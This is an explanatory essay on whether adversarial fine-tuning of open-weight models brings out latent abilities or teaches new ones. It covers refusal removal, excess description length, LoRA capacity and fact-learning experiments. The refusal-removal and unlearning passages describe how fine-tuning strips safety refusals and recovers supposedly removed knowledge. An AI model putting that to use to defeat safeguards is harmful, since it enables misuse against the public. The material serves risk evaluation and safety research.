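# Does adversarial fine-tuning of open-weight models reveal latent capability or teach new capability?

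## What it means to reveal or to teach a capability

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model to make it more useful for doing harm. An attacker can do this to any open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Evaluators do it too, to estimate what an attacker could achieve. Afterwards, the model may score far higher on tests of dangerous work.

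Fine-tuning can produce such a gain in two ways. It can bring out a latent capability, meaning knowledge or skill that was already in the weights but didn't show in the model's ordinary answers. Researchers call this elicitation. It can also teach a new capability by adding knowledge or skill that the weights lacked. Experiments can address how much of each occurs. Whether the answer should change how anyone judges the risk of releasing weights is a separate question, since an attacker who ends up with a capable model may not care where the capability came from.

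### Where a model's abilities come from

A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Storing the date of a treaty helps the model predict the end of a sentence about it, and being able to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum. Nobody specifies which facts and skills the model should learn this way, so there is no list of them when pretraining ends. Without that list, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has elicited a capability or taught a new one.

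Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write four more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, so that it answers the question instead. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and the algorithm makes them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them (a person, another model, or a program that checks the arithmetic), and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

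People often describe supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that these labels do not settle whether a model gained a new ability. Example answers from a stronger model can carry behaviour that the trained model would never have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning may only make an old behaviour more frequent. Their case about reinforcement learning rests on a short piece of mathematics. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Under that penalty, the ideal end point gives each response y a probability proportional to

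p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the response's probability before training, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies what was already there. A response that starts out a thousand times rarer than its rival overtakes it once its reward advantage exceeds about 6.9β (6.9 being the natural logarithm of 1,000), so a test score can leap although the model has acquired nothing. A response with probability zero stays at zero. Li and Liu allow that reinforcement learning can create abilities when developers couple it with search, tools or an environment that supplies new information.

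Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of hardware, so people usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices, and LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + γBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

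*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, found in its experiments that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded what the added parameters could hold. Even a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest kind, trains about 3 million parameters for the 8-billion-parameter open-weight model Llama 3.1, which is ample room for thousands of new facts. The small number of added parameters therefore doesn't show that LoRA can only bring out old abilities.

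Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, and pretraining alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Someone who downloads open weights gets the trained model free and pays only for the fine-tuning. They also don't need the developer's permission to fine-tune it, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can forbid outsiders to fine-tune, or allow it on its own servers under its own rules. Bengio and colleagues add that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and they put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks.

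### Removing refusals and adding ability

Adversarial fine-tuning covers two different operations. Refusal removal stops a model declining harmful requests and does not aim to make it more capable. Domain capability training aims to make it better at tasks in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did both to OpenAI's model gpt-oss before its release. An extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. This is expected because developers mostly train refusals in at a late stage, on top of what the model learned in pretraining, so removing them uncovers existing ability without adding any.

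Removing a model's refusals and training it in a domain can both raise its test scores, so the two are easy to confuse. The ordinary gpt-oss scored exactly 0 on one biology test because it refused to answer, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains from their biology training partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. The fair baseline for measuring the effect of domain training is therefore the model with its refusals already removed, which they also tested. They point out that fine-tuning for ordinary science or security work can increase dangerous ability as a by-product.

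Domain training may add factual knowledge or skill. A fact here is something that can't be worked out from other facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. General knowledge rules out a million years ago, but it can't settle which of the two years is right. A skill is a procedure that carries over to new cases, such as long division or finding the fault in a program. Practicing some divisions improves performance on others, even in someone who could not divide at all before, whereas learning one founding year doesn't help with the next. Real tasks, including dangerous ones, usually require both facts and skills, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence.

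### Three models that score zero

In an invented example, a tester has a list of 150 small railway stations with the exact day each one opened, and no date gives any clue to another. The tester uses 100 of the stations for a test. The questions are terse ("Opening of Ashcombe?"), and an answer counts only if the day, month and year are all right. Three models take the test, and all score 0.

Model A declines every question because its developer trained it not to discuss transport infrastructure. Model B misinterprets the questions as being about opening hours and gives the ticket office's hours. Model C interprets the questions correctly and gives a hundred dates, but all of them are wrong. Suppose that A and B each have 80 of the hundred correct dates stored in their weights and that C has none.

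The score of 0 does not show this difference. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score, because a score records only what the model does. Reading the replies may not reveal the difference either. A refusal looks the same whether or not the model has the ability, and a model that replies with ticket-office hours may or may not also have the dates. Even C's wrong dates could have come from a model whose developer had deliberately trained it on false answers.

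The tester then fine-tunes each model on the other fifty stations, using the correct dates as example answers, and asks the same hundred questions again. In the ideal case, the results look like this.

| Model | Test score before | Trained stations right afterwards (of 50) | Test score afterwards (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, refuses | 0 | 50 | about 80 |
| B, misreads the task | 0 | 50 | about 80 |
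| C, lacks the dates | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In A, training on fifty answered questions is enough to stop the model declining to answer. B may need only one or two examples. Donoway and colleagues observe that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, among them "4" and "a simple addition problem", and that a single example can show which kind the task calls for. C memorises the fifty dates it saw and learns nothing about the rest, but it can seem to have improved more than it has because all its replies are now dates in the tester's format. Models learn format quickly, before they learn the ability itself, so an early jump in score during training is weak evidence that anything beyond format has changed.

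Real results would be messier. Fifty examples might bring out only sixty of A's eighty dates, or fail to shift the refusals at all, so a low score after training shows less than a high one. The design also depends on the dates being independent. If every station on a branch line had opened on the same day, C could have learned the date for the whole line from one station and scored well above zero. If the hundred questions had been long divisions, fifty worked examples might have taught C something that carried over to them.

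### Three working tests for a latent ability

The simplest test for a latent capability is to ask the model the same question many times. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If the right answer comes up in one attempt out of a hundred on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. Li and Liu treat success under repeated sampling as the key evidence that a later gain only amplified something the model already did rarely.

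This test is unreliable unless it accounts for guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten independent random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. If the tester let Model C guess a thousand times per station, choosing at random among the 29,000 or so days in eighty years, it would hit the correct date for about three of its hundred stations. Language models also give almost every string of text at least a tiny probability, which is why Li and Liu reject "the model could have produced it" as a standard and ask what the model can produce within a practical budget.

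Another approach is to see how little training brings the ability out. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between an untouched model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters at 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, about enough for 200 of the railway dates. That seems too little to contain half of a newly taught skill. *Bits That Count* (2026) also varies the data and finds that a single example is in many cases enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. It uses excess description length, an estimate in bits of how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data, and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching.

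Deeb and Roger reasonably object to relying on speed or quantity alone, because there is no reliable baseline. If an ability returns after 200 training steps, it is unclear whether that is few enough to show that the ability was there before. Some developers also build models to be slow to fine-tune, so an ability can take a long time to return even if it was never removed from the weights.

Deeb and Roger use the test from the railway example, in which a model is trained on some items and the gain is measured on unrelated held-out ones. They applied it to models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Retraining on 628 questions recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on 157 others, so most of the knowledge had never been removed. For facts, this is the clearest of the three tests, provided that the same training doesn't improve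 held-out accuracy in a model that never learned the facts. The test doesn't work for skills, because a newly taught skill also carries over to new items. Deeb and Roger filtered one of their question sets partly because it included questions that test skills.

The tests can give conflicting results for the same model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked three open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled a thousand answers to each. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. The researchers had also trained a simple classifier on other questions to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in a thousand attempts. Repeated sampling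 would class those facts as absent, but the weights plainly contain some trace of them. One can reply that recognising an answer is less than being able to give it, and this reply has some force in the case of an attacker who needs the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues treat knowledge as a matter of degree, measured as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which a given scoring method ranks the right one higher. Li and Liu likewise treat reachability as dependent on the model, the sampling method and the budget: some behaviours appear every time, some once in a thousand attempts, and some only after a long chain of individually unlikely steps. Calling an ability latent therefore means little without saying how much sampling or training it takes to bring out. The amount needed can also fall after a model is released. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation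 Game*, note numerous cases in which people drew previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after the initial release. If the model's weights were open, the developer could not recall the copies containing an ability that nobody knew about at release.

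## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

Two fine-tuning runs can use the same examples and start and finish at the same scores, yet differ greatly in how much the model had to learn. Donoway and colleagues devised excess description length (EDL) to measure that difference in bits. EDL comes from the theory of data compression, where better predictions allow shorter codes.

### Loss as a code length

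For each training example, the software calculates a loss, which is higher when the model gave the correct answer a lower probability. If that probability was p, the loss in bits is −log₂ p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and about 0.71 gives half a bit.

These are the same bits used to measure file sizes. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the model. They can agree on short codes for the answers that the model makes likely and longer codes for the rest. By Shannon's source coding theorem, the best such code uses about −log₂ p bits for an answer with probability p. This is the model's loss on that answer, so the loss measures how much information the sender still has to supply. In the railway example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the roughly 29,000 possible days has a loss of 14.8 bits on each opening date, and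 a model that puts almost all its probability on the right day has a loss near zero.

### From code length to EDL

Donoway and colleagues explain the next step with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Both have the original model, the training questions and the exact training settings, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time, each encoded using the current model, instead of sending the new weights, which might run to billions of numbers. Bob decodes the first answer, and both train their copies of the original model on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. The slightly improved model can then encode the second answer in fewer bits. After they have repeated this for every answer, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice.

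The total cost is the sum of the losses, with each loss taken just before the model trains on that example. The technical name for this sum is the prequential minimum description length, or MDL:

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

MDL is the area under the training loss curve during the first pass through the data. Further passes add nothing to it, because Bob already has the answers and can repeat the training himself.

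Not all of those bits improve the model. If the answers are partly unpredictable, even a perfect model goes on paying for the unpredictable part. The finished model's average loss on new examples, L_test, estimates that continuing price. EDL subtracts it once for each of the n training examples:

EDL = MDL − n × L_test

This is the same as adding up how much worse the model did on each training example when first given it than the finished model does on a typical new example.

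Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 examples, and the loss per example starts at 3.0 bits and ends at 0.5. In one run, the first three losses are 3.0, 1.5 and 0.8, and the other 997 are all 0.5. The MDL is the sum of these losses, 503.8 bits. Encoding all 1,000 examples at the final loss would take 500 bits, so the EDL is the remaining 3.8 bits. In another run, the loss falls evenly from 3.0 to 0.5 over the 1,000 examples. The average loss is 1.75 bits, so the MDL is 1,750 bits and the EDL is 1,250. Comparing only the scores before and after training would show no difference between the runs, but the second run's EDL is about 330 times larger.

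Alice never sends a description of the model, so it is not obvious that these excess bits end up in the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives a proof for a close relative of EDL called regret, which subtracts the finished model's loss on the training examples instead of its loss on new ones. It proves that regret is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe the trained parameters with a code suited to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

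For facts, it matters a great deal whether the finished model's loss is measured on training examples or new ones. Model C in the railway example lacked all the dates and memorised the fifty it trained on. Sending those fifty answers took about 740 bits. Since the finished model predicts all fifty, the regret is also about 740 bits. But its loss on other stations is still 14.8 bits each, so its EDL is zero. The weights contain fifty new dates, but EDL doesn't count them because they don't help with any other question. A model can therefore learn many isolated facts and still have a low EDL, unless it is tested on those same facts.

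### What makes EDL large or small

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases, the first to check that EDL doesn't just measure the amount of training. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose answers are picked at random from four equally likely options. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode, so the MDL is about 2,000 bits. The model may memorise every answer after enough passes, but it still needs 2 bits for each new question, so the EDL is zero. More training doesn't raise it, and overtraining can even make it negative, because a model that has memorised random answers may become confidently wrong about new questions.

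A single example can also settle which rule applies. Say eight rules are initially equally plausible, and for a particular question seven of them give "no" and one gives "yes". If the correct answer is "yes", the model gave it a probability of one eighth, so the loss is 3 bits and the example rules out the other seven rules. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit on average, but a surprising one can carry more. (Donoway and colleagues cap one example's contribution at the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which holds on average but not in every case.) From those 3 bits, the model can now answer every question the rule covers, perhaps millions of them. Donoway and colleagues describe elicitation in this way, with the weights holding several competent ways of responding and the example picking one.

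Other tasks consist of many separate pieces, and learning one piece doesn't help with the next. Take a hundred railway stations again, but let both the training questions and the test questions come at random from the same hundred, and let the model learn a date the first time it sees it. With K separate pieces worth Δ bits each, the expected EDL after n examples is

EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

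For K = 100 and Δ = 14.8, ten questions give an EDL of about 7 bits, or 0.7 bits per question. The model has been trained on at most ten stations by then, so its test performance has barely improved. The average per question peaks at about 4.4 bits near the 179th question, when training has covered about 83 stations. After that, most questions are repeats, so the total levels off at 1,480 bits and the average declines. Real models usually need far more than one exposure to learn an unfamiliar fact, which would make the rise slower.

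Models learn a task's format before the ability it tests, so the loss drops sharply at first, and the early part of a run that teaches a new ability can look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the answer, or conveying the format beforehand with instructions and a few examples in the prompt.

EDL also depends on the test's mix of subjects. If fine-tuning saves 1 bit per question on a subject that makes up 2% of the test, and nothing on the rest, the average saving is only 0.02 bits per question. A large gain in one narrow field could therefore barely change the result on a broad science test, which makes EDL awkward for measuring specialised dangerous knowledge.

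### Expected signatures of elicitation and teaching

Measuring EDL at several training set sizes gives more information than measuring it at one. The table shows these measurements for the two invented runs above, assuming that training stops after the stated number of examples and that the loss stays at 0.5 after reaching it.

| Training examples | EDL per example, fast drop (bits) | EDL per example, even decline (bits) |
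|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0038 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.00038 | 0.125 |

In the fast run, the first few examples produce all the improvement, so the average only falls as the training set grows. In the slow run, the average rises a hundredfold before it falls. Donoway and colleagues predict the first pattern for elicitation and the second for teaching. They also expect total EDL, relative to the improvement, to be small for elicitation and large for teaching.

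Donoway and colleagues also predict that small adapters such as LoRA will do markedly worse than fine-tuning the whole model on the same data when each trained parameter has to carry too much generalizable information. This amount is the EDL divided by the number of trained parameters. They put the threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. With an adapter of 1,000 parameters, the two invented runs come to 0.0038 and 1.25 bits per parameter. The first is well below its threshold. The second is in the range where performance starts to suffer, so the adapter might never get the loss down to 0.5, and the developer would then have to train more parameters.

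The figure for teaching is consistent with independent estimates of how much a parameter can hold. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capitals of countries, and found that they store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter for adapters on a very small model, and 2.0 to 2.5 for the smallest adapters on models from the Qwen2.5 family. These figures measure raw memorisation, and an adapter will normally hold less in generalisable form. An adapter that starts to have trouble learning somewhere above 1 bit per parameter may therefore be running out of capacity, as adapters did in the Thinking Machines experiments.

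The threshold for elicitation is harder to explain. It is 20 to 340 times lower than those storage limits, so an adapter that falls behind at that point can't be full. It may have room for the information but too few trainable parameters to push the model in the right direction. Donoway and colleagues describe both thresholds as empirical observations and leave their theoretical basis open. The exact values are also uncertain because technical details can shift them. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, an adapter on an untrained model stored 0.71 bits per parameter, and adding one trainable parameter that scaled the model's output raised this to 3.23.

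### Experimental tests

*Bits That Count*, the experimental companion to the theory, tests models from several families, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Throughout, as expected, EDL fell steadily with more data when fine-tuning elicited existing capability and rose at first when it taught new capability.

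The random-label check also came out as predicted, with EDL falling to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the training answers among the questions. A long training run on a big model therefore doesn't by itself produce a large EDL.

The pre-teaching experiment is the most informative because it changes what the model knows and then measures the effect. Donoway and colleagues chose a task that had shown the teaching pattern. They taught the model to multiply, using problems in ordinary operator notation, then fine-tuned it on the task and measured EDL again. The task now showed the elicitation pattern, and they report that the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Since the target task was the same both times, the model's prior knowledge can explain the difference, but the task's difficulty cannot.

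In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. Because the choice was random, this is an upper bound on the number elicitation requires, and a better choice might need fewer. Performance rose with the number of trained parameters along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The same curve fitted different subjects, answer formats, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason at length before answering, and giving the models more computation at answering time did not change this pattern. The researchers suggest that each trained parameter helps the model reach knowledge it already has. Their results are consistent with that, but training so few parameters shows only that the change was small, not where the resulting ability came from.

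### Can a new ability be cheap?

Pre-teaching shows that prior knowledge can let a model learn a task with little fine-tuning. An evaluator has to reason in the opposite direction, inferring that a model already had an ability because it needed little fine-tuning. This inference is weaker, because a model can also learn some new things with little fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new while adding very little information. If a model that can already shift letters along the alphabet is fine-tuned on messages in a cipher whose shift somebody picked yesterday, it only has to learn which of 25 possible shifts was used. That takes about 4.6 bits, and one example may be enough. The EDL curve would look like elicitation, even though the model could not have known the shift in advance. One could fairly reply that the real ability was shifting letters, which the model already had.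 That reply does not work for an eight-digit passcode, which no existing skill supplies. The passcode is only about 27 bits, but the length of a piece of information has very little to do with its value to the person who wants it.

The theory has the same problem. In the eight-rule case, the calculation depends only on the probabilities the model starts with, so the result is the same whether pretraining stored the correct rule or the rule is just simple enough for the model to reach in one step from what it knows. A low EDL means that the ability was either in the weights or close to something in them.

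The pre-teaching experiment answers this objection when two versions of a model are compared on the same task. If one version needs a hundred times less information than the other, the task's simplicity can't explain the difference. But an evaluator with a newly released model usually has only one measurement of one model, and there the objection still applies. To interpret that measurement, one would want to know how little information teaching can require, which could be found by measuring EDL on new rules of increasing complexity in models that certainly lacked them. Low EDL is better evidence of latent capability when the skill has many independent parts than when it is simple. If a model starts solving a wide variety of hard problems after taking in 4 bits, those bits could not plausibly have contained the method.

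Measurements on finished adapters suggest that these numbers depend on both the model and the dataset. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained LoRA adapters for seven base models on the same three datasets, then compressed them to find the smallest file that preserved 90% of the improvement on held-out examples. The file sizes differed substantially between models, and so did the ranking of the datasets by file size. A cut-off in bits that works for one model may therefore misclassify the same task in another.

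David and colleagues also found a case in which fewer bits gave a better model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions with correct final answers but with worked reasoning taken from other questions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. After heavy compression, the same adapter scored 82.9%, above the original model's score. In one variant, a version of the adapter cut down to rank 1 scored 81.4% with one bit per value but only 39.6% with 16 bits. The improvement can hardly come from the mismatched reasoning. The correct final answers did provide information, so this isn't proof of elicitation, but the simplest explanation is that the compressed update brings out arithmetic the model could already do. The result also means that an adapter's size is a poor guide to how much useful information it contains.

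### When existing abilities look expensive

A high EDL doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model something new either. Donoway and colleagues stress that the measure depends on the training algorithm. The simplest example is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. If it is ten times smaller, the loss falls more slowly, so the MDL rises even if the final model is the same. A developer who elicited a latent ability with a low enough learning rate could see the even decline from the worked example and wrongly conclude that the model had learned something new.

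Batch size has a similar effect. Training software usually processes several examples before each update, and each example is counted at the loss the model had before that update. With batches of 32, the first batch in the worked example contributes 32 × 3.0 bits. Even if the loss then drops to 0.5, the EDL is 80 bits instead of 3.8. Donoway and colleagues consider the dependence on the algorithm meaningful, because some training methods extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise holding the method fixed in any comparison. That is sensible, but the dependence makes a reported number of bits hard to interpret without the training settings.

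Very small EDL values are also hard to measure because EDL is the difference between two large sums, 503.8 and 500 bits in the fast run. If the losses on individual examples vary with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the sum over 1,000 examples varies by about 32 bits by chance. One run can therefore distinguish 1,250 bits from roughly zero, but not 4 bits from 20. Donoway and colleagues recommend publishing confidence intervals, especially for small datasets.

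They also make clear that EDL measures how much information it took for a model to predict new answers better, not whether the model understands the subject. The number of bits would be the same whether the improvement came from a grasp of the subject or from a statistical shortcut that happens to work on the test.

The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, which is its most important limit for adversarial fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning for their worst-case training of gpt-oss, and reinforcement learning has no list of correct answers for Alice to send. The difference between the methods can be very large. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, changing only 13 numbers, or 208 bits in total. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised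 fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues think the reason is that supervised training makes the model learn everything in an example solution, including its wording and layout as well as the method. A reward only indicates whether an attempt succeeded. With four attempts per problem and a right-or-wrong reward, that is at most 4 bits per problem on each pass, and irrelevant details tend to cancel out over many attempts. The same improvement can therefore appear to require much more information under supervised training than under reinforcement learning, so a supervised measurement may overstate what an attacker would need.

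Morris and colleagues suggest that 208 bits can be enough because the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Two other findings fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to their best performance, and Qwen models needed about ten times fewer than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All the experiments were on mathematics, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to fields such as science, where an answer may depend on a fact the model has never seen.

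## Experiments on teaching models new facts

If a model lacks a fact, fine-tuning can supply it only from the training data. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained model on a mixture of facts it already had and facts it lacked, then measured how quickly it learned each kind and what happened to the rest of its knowledge. They concluded that language models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and learn to use it better in fine-tuning. Their results also show, however, that fine-tuning can teach new facts.

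### Sorting facts by repeated sampling

The model was the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S. The facts came from EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from the public database Wikidata. Each question is about one detail of one subject, such as a town's location or a company's founder.

To find out which facts the model had already learned, Gekhman and colleagues asked it each question using ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved questions of the same type. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, for which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers generated with some randomness. They used these 170 answers to sort each question into one of four categories.

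| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Random answers (160) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

The capital of Toledo District, for example, is MaybeKnown because the greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. WeaklyKnown facts come closest to latent knowledge.

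The label "Unknown" seems to be mostly right, although it only means that 170 attempts failed, and *Inside-Out* later found traces of facts that a thousand attempts had missed. An answer had to match the reference exactly to be marked correct, but when the researchers read 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. This is the held-out test from the railway example, and the result for Unknown facts is like the result for the dates that Model C lacked.

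### Slow learning and damage to other facts

Each training set had 6,142 questions. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all and trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. When half the examples were Unknown, the model soon learned most of the Known examples (the first three categories together) but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Accuracy on separate questions typically peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, which is when a developer tracking it would normally stop training.

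The researchers continued training, and by epoch 50 the model answered every training question correctly, including all the Unknown ones. It learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and a footnote explains that this slow convergence is what the researchers mean when they write that models "struggle" to acquire new facts. Fifty passes over 6,142 one-line questions take about 2,400 weight updates, which is hardly an obstacle for anyone who can fine-tune the model. The 100% accuracy was measured on the training questions themselves, so it doesn't establish that the model could have answered the same questions in different words.

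The slow learning also had a cost. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the accuracy on test questions, none of whose answers appeared in training:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the whole training set made up of Known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for Unknown examples. In the even mixture, when the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, K is 0.5 and U is 0, so the predicted accuracy is about 40.6%. Once it has learned the Unknown ones too, the prediction falls to 36.4%, slightly below the prediction before it has learned any examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. On seven types of question that were absent from training, the coefficients for K and U had the same signs but were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0.

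A training set with more Unknown facts also has fewer Known ones, which might have explained the decline. To check, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples and trained on what remained. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without the Unknown examples did clearly better, so learning the new facts was itself harmful. The model trained only on Unknown facts did worst. Its test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at epoch 50. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which it had answered reliably before fine-tuning, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

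The experiment also shows a clear case of elicitation. A model trained on MaybeKnown facts got 69.9% of other MaybeKnown questions right, compared with 60.1% for a model trained on HighlyKnown facts. Neither training set contained the answers, so the higher score must come from better use of knowledge already in the weights. A developer's choice of training facts can therefore affect how much of its existing knowledge a model uses, even when none of those facts is new.

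All this comes from one model and very short answers. Later experiments have tested other models, other facts and the reasons for the damage.

### How much a latent trace helps

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tracked individual facts through training. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard medical vocabulary that gives each of its 18,961 concepts a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. If all codes are equally likely, each carries about 14.2 bits, close to the 14.8 bits of a railway date.

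Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right code for 22 of 800 terms (2.8%). The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter on all 800 terms, with five wordings of each question. After 20 epochs, the model had given the right code at least once for 71.9% of the terms.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had also sampled 50 answers per term before training and classed a code as latent if any of them was correct. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn a latent code, or 1.0 if at least a tenth of the samples had been correct, and 11.4 epochs to learn a code without a detectable trace. A latent trace was not required, since the model learned 69.7% of the codes without one by epoch 20. They tried only one training configuration, and they note earlier work suggesting that training for up to 100 epochs may teach nearly all the codes without a trace.

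Learning speed is a risky way to detect latent knowledge, as this experiment shows. Only a small minority of the 800 codes were latent. Around epoch 4, the model was learning the others at nearly 10% per epoch, so most of the codes it learned then had no detectable trace. Early learning is some evidence that a fact was latent, but if latent facts are rare, most facts learned early may still be new. Deeb and Roger's objection that speed has no reliable baseline applies here even though the two averages differ by a factor of four.

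For a held-out test, the researchers trained the model on 400 codes from a second vocabulary, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 379 others that it had previously got wrong. Only 22 of these (5.8%) became correct at any point in the 20 epochs. The gains were concentrated among the 40 or so codes with a latent trace, and the chance of a gain was negligible for the rest. Training on some codes thus helped the model produce a few others that it already partly knew, but did not teach it the ones it didn't know.

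Training damaged existing knowledge here too. Of 43 Gene Ontology codes that the model initially got right, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. Codes in the training set went wrong at about a tenth of the rate of the others.

### Why new facts damage old ones

The damage is hard to study in a commercial model because nobody knows exactly what was in its pretraining data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person has six details, such as a birthplace and an employer. The tests use sentences about each person that were not in the training data, so memorizing exact wording doesn't help.

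Learning went through three phases. A model first picked up general statistics, such as which employers are common. Its performance then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals. During the flat period, the attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, were learning to look up the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by copying attention patterns from a partly trained model into a new one. When the patterns came from after the flat period, the new model had no flat period. A fully trained language model can already do this kind of lookup, so fine-tuning can start at the phase where the model learns individual facts.

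When the researchers then fine-tuned on new people, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. It learned the new facts with more training. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the old knowledge recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The attention patterns barely changed, and a simple network without attention layers reproduced the main effects. This suggests that the effects arise in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and act as a store of facts.

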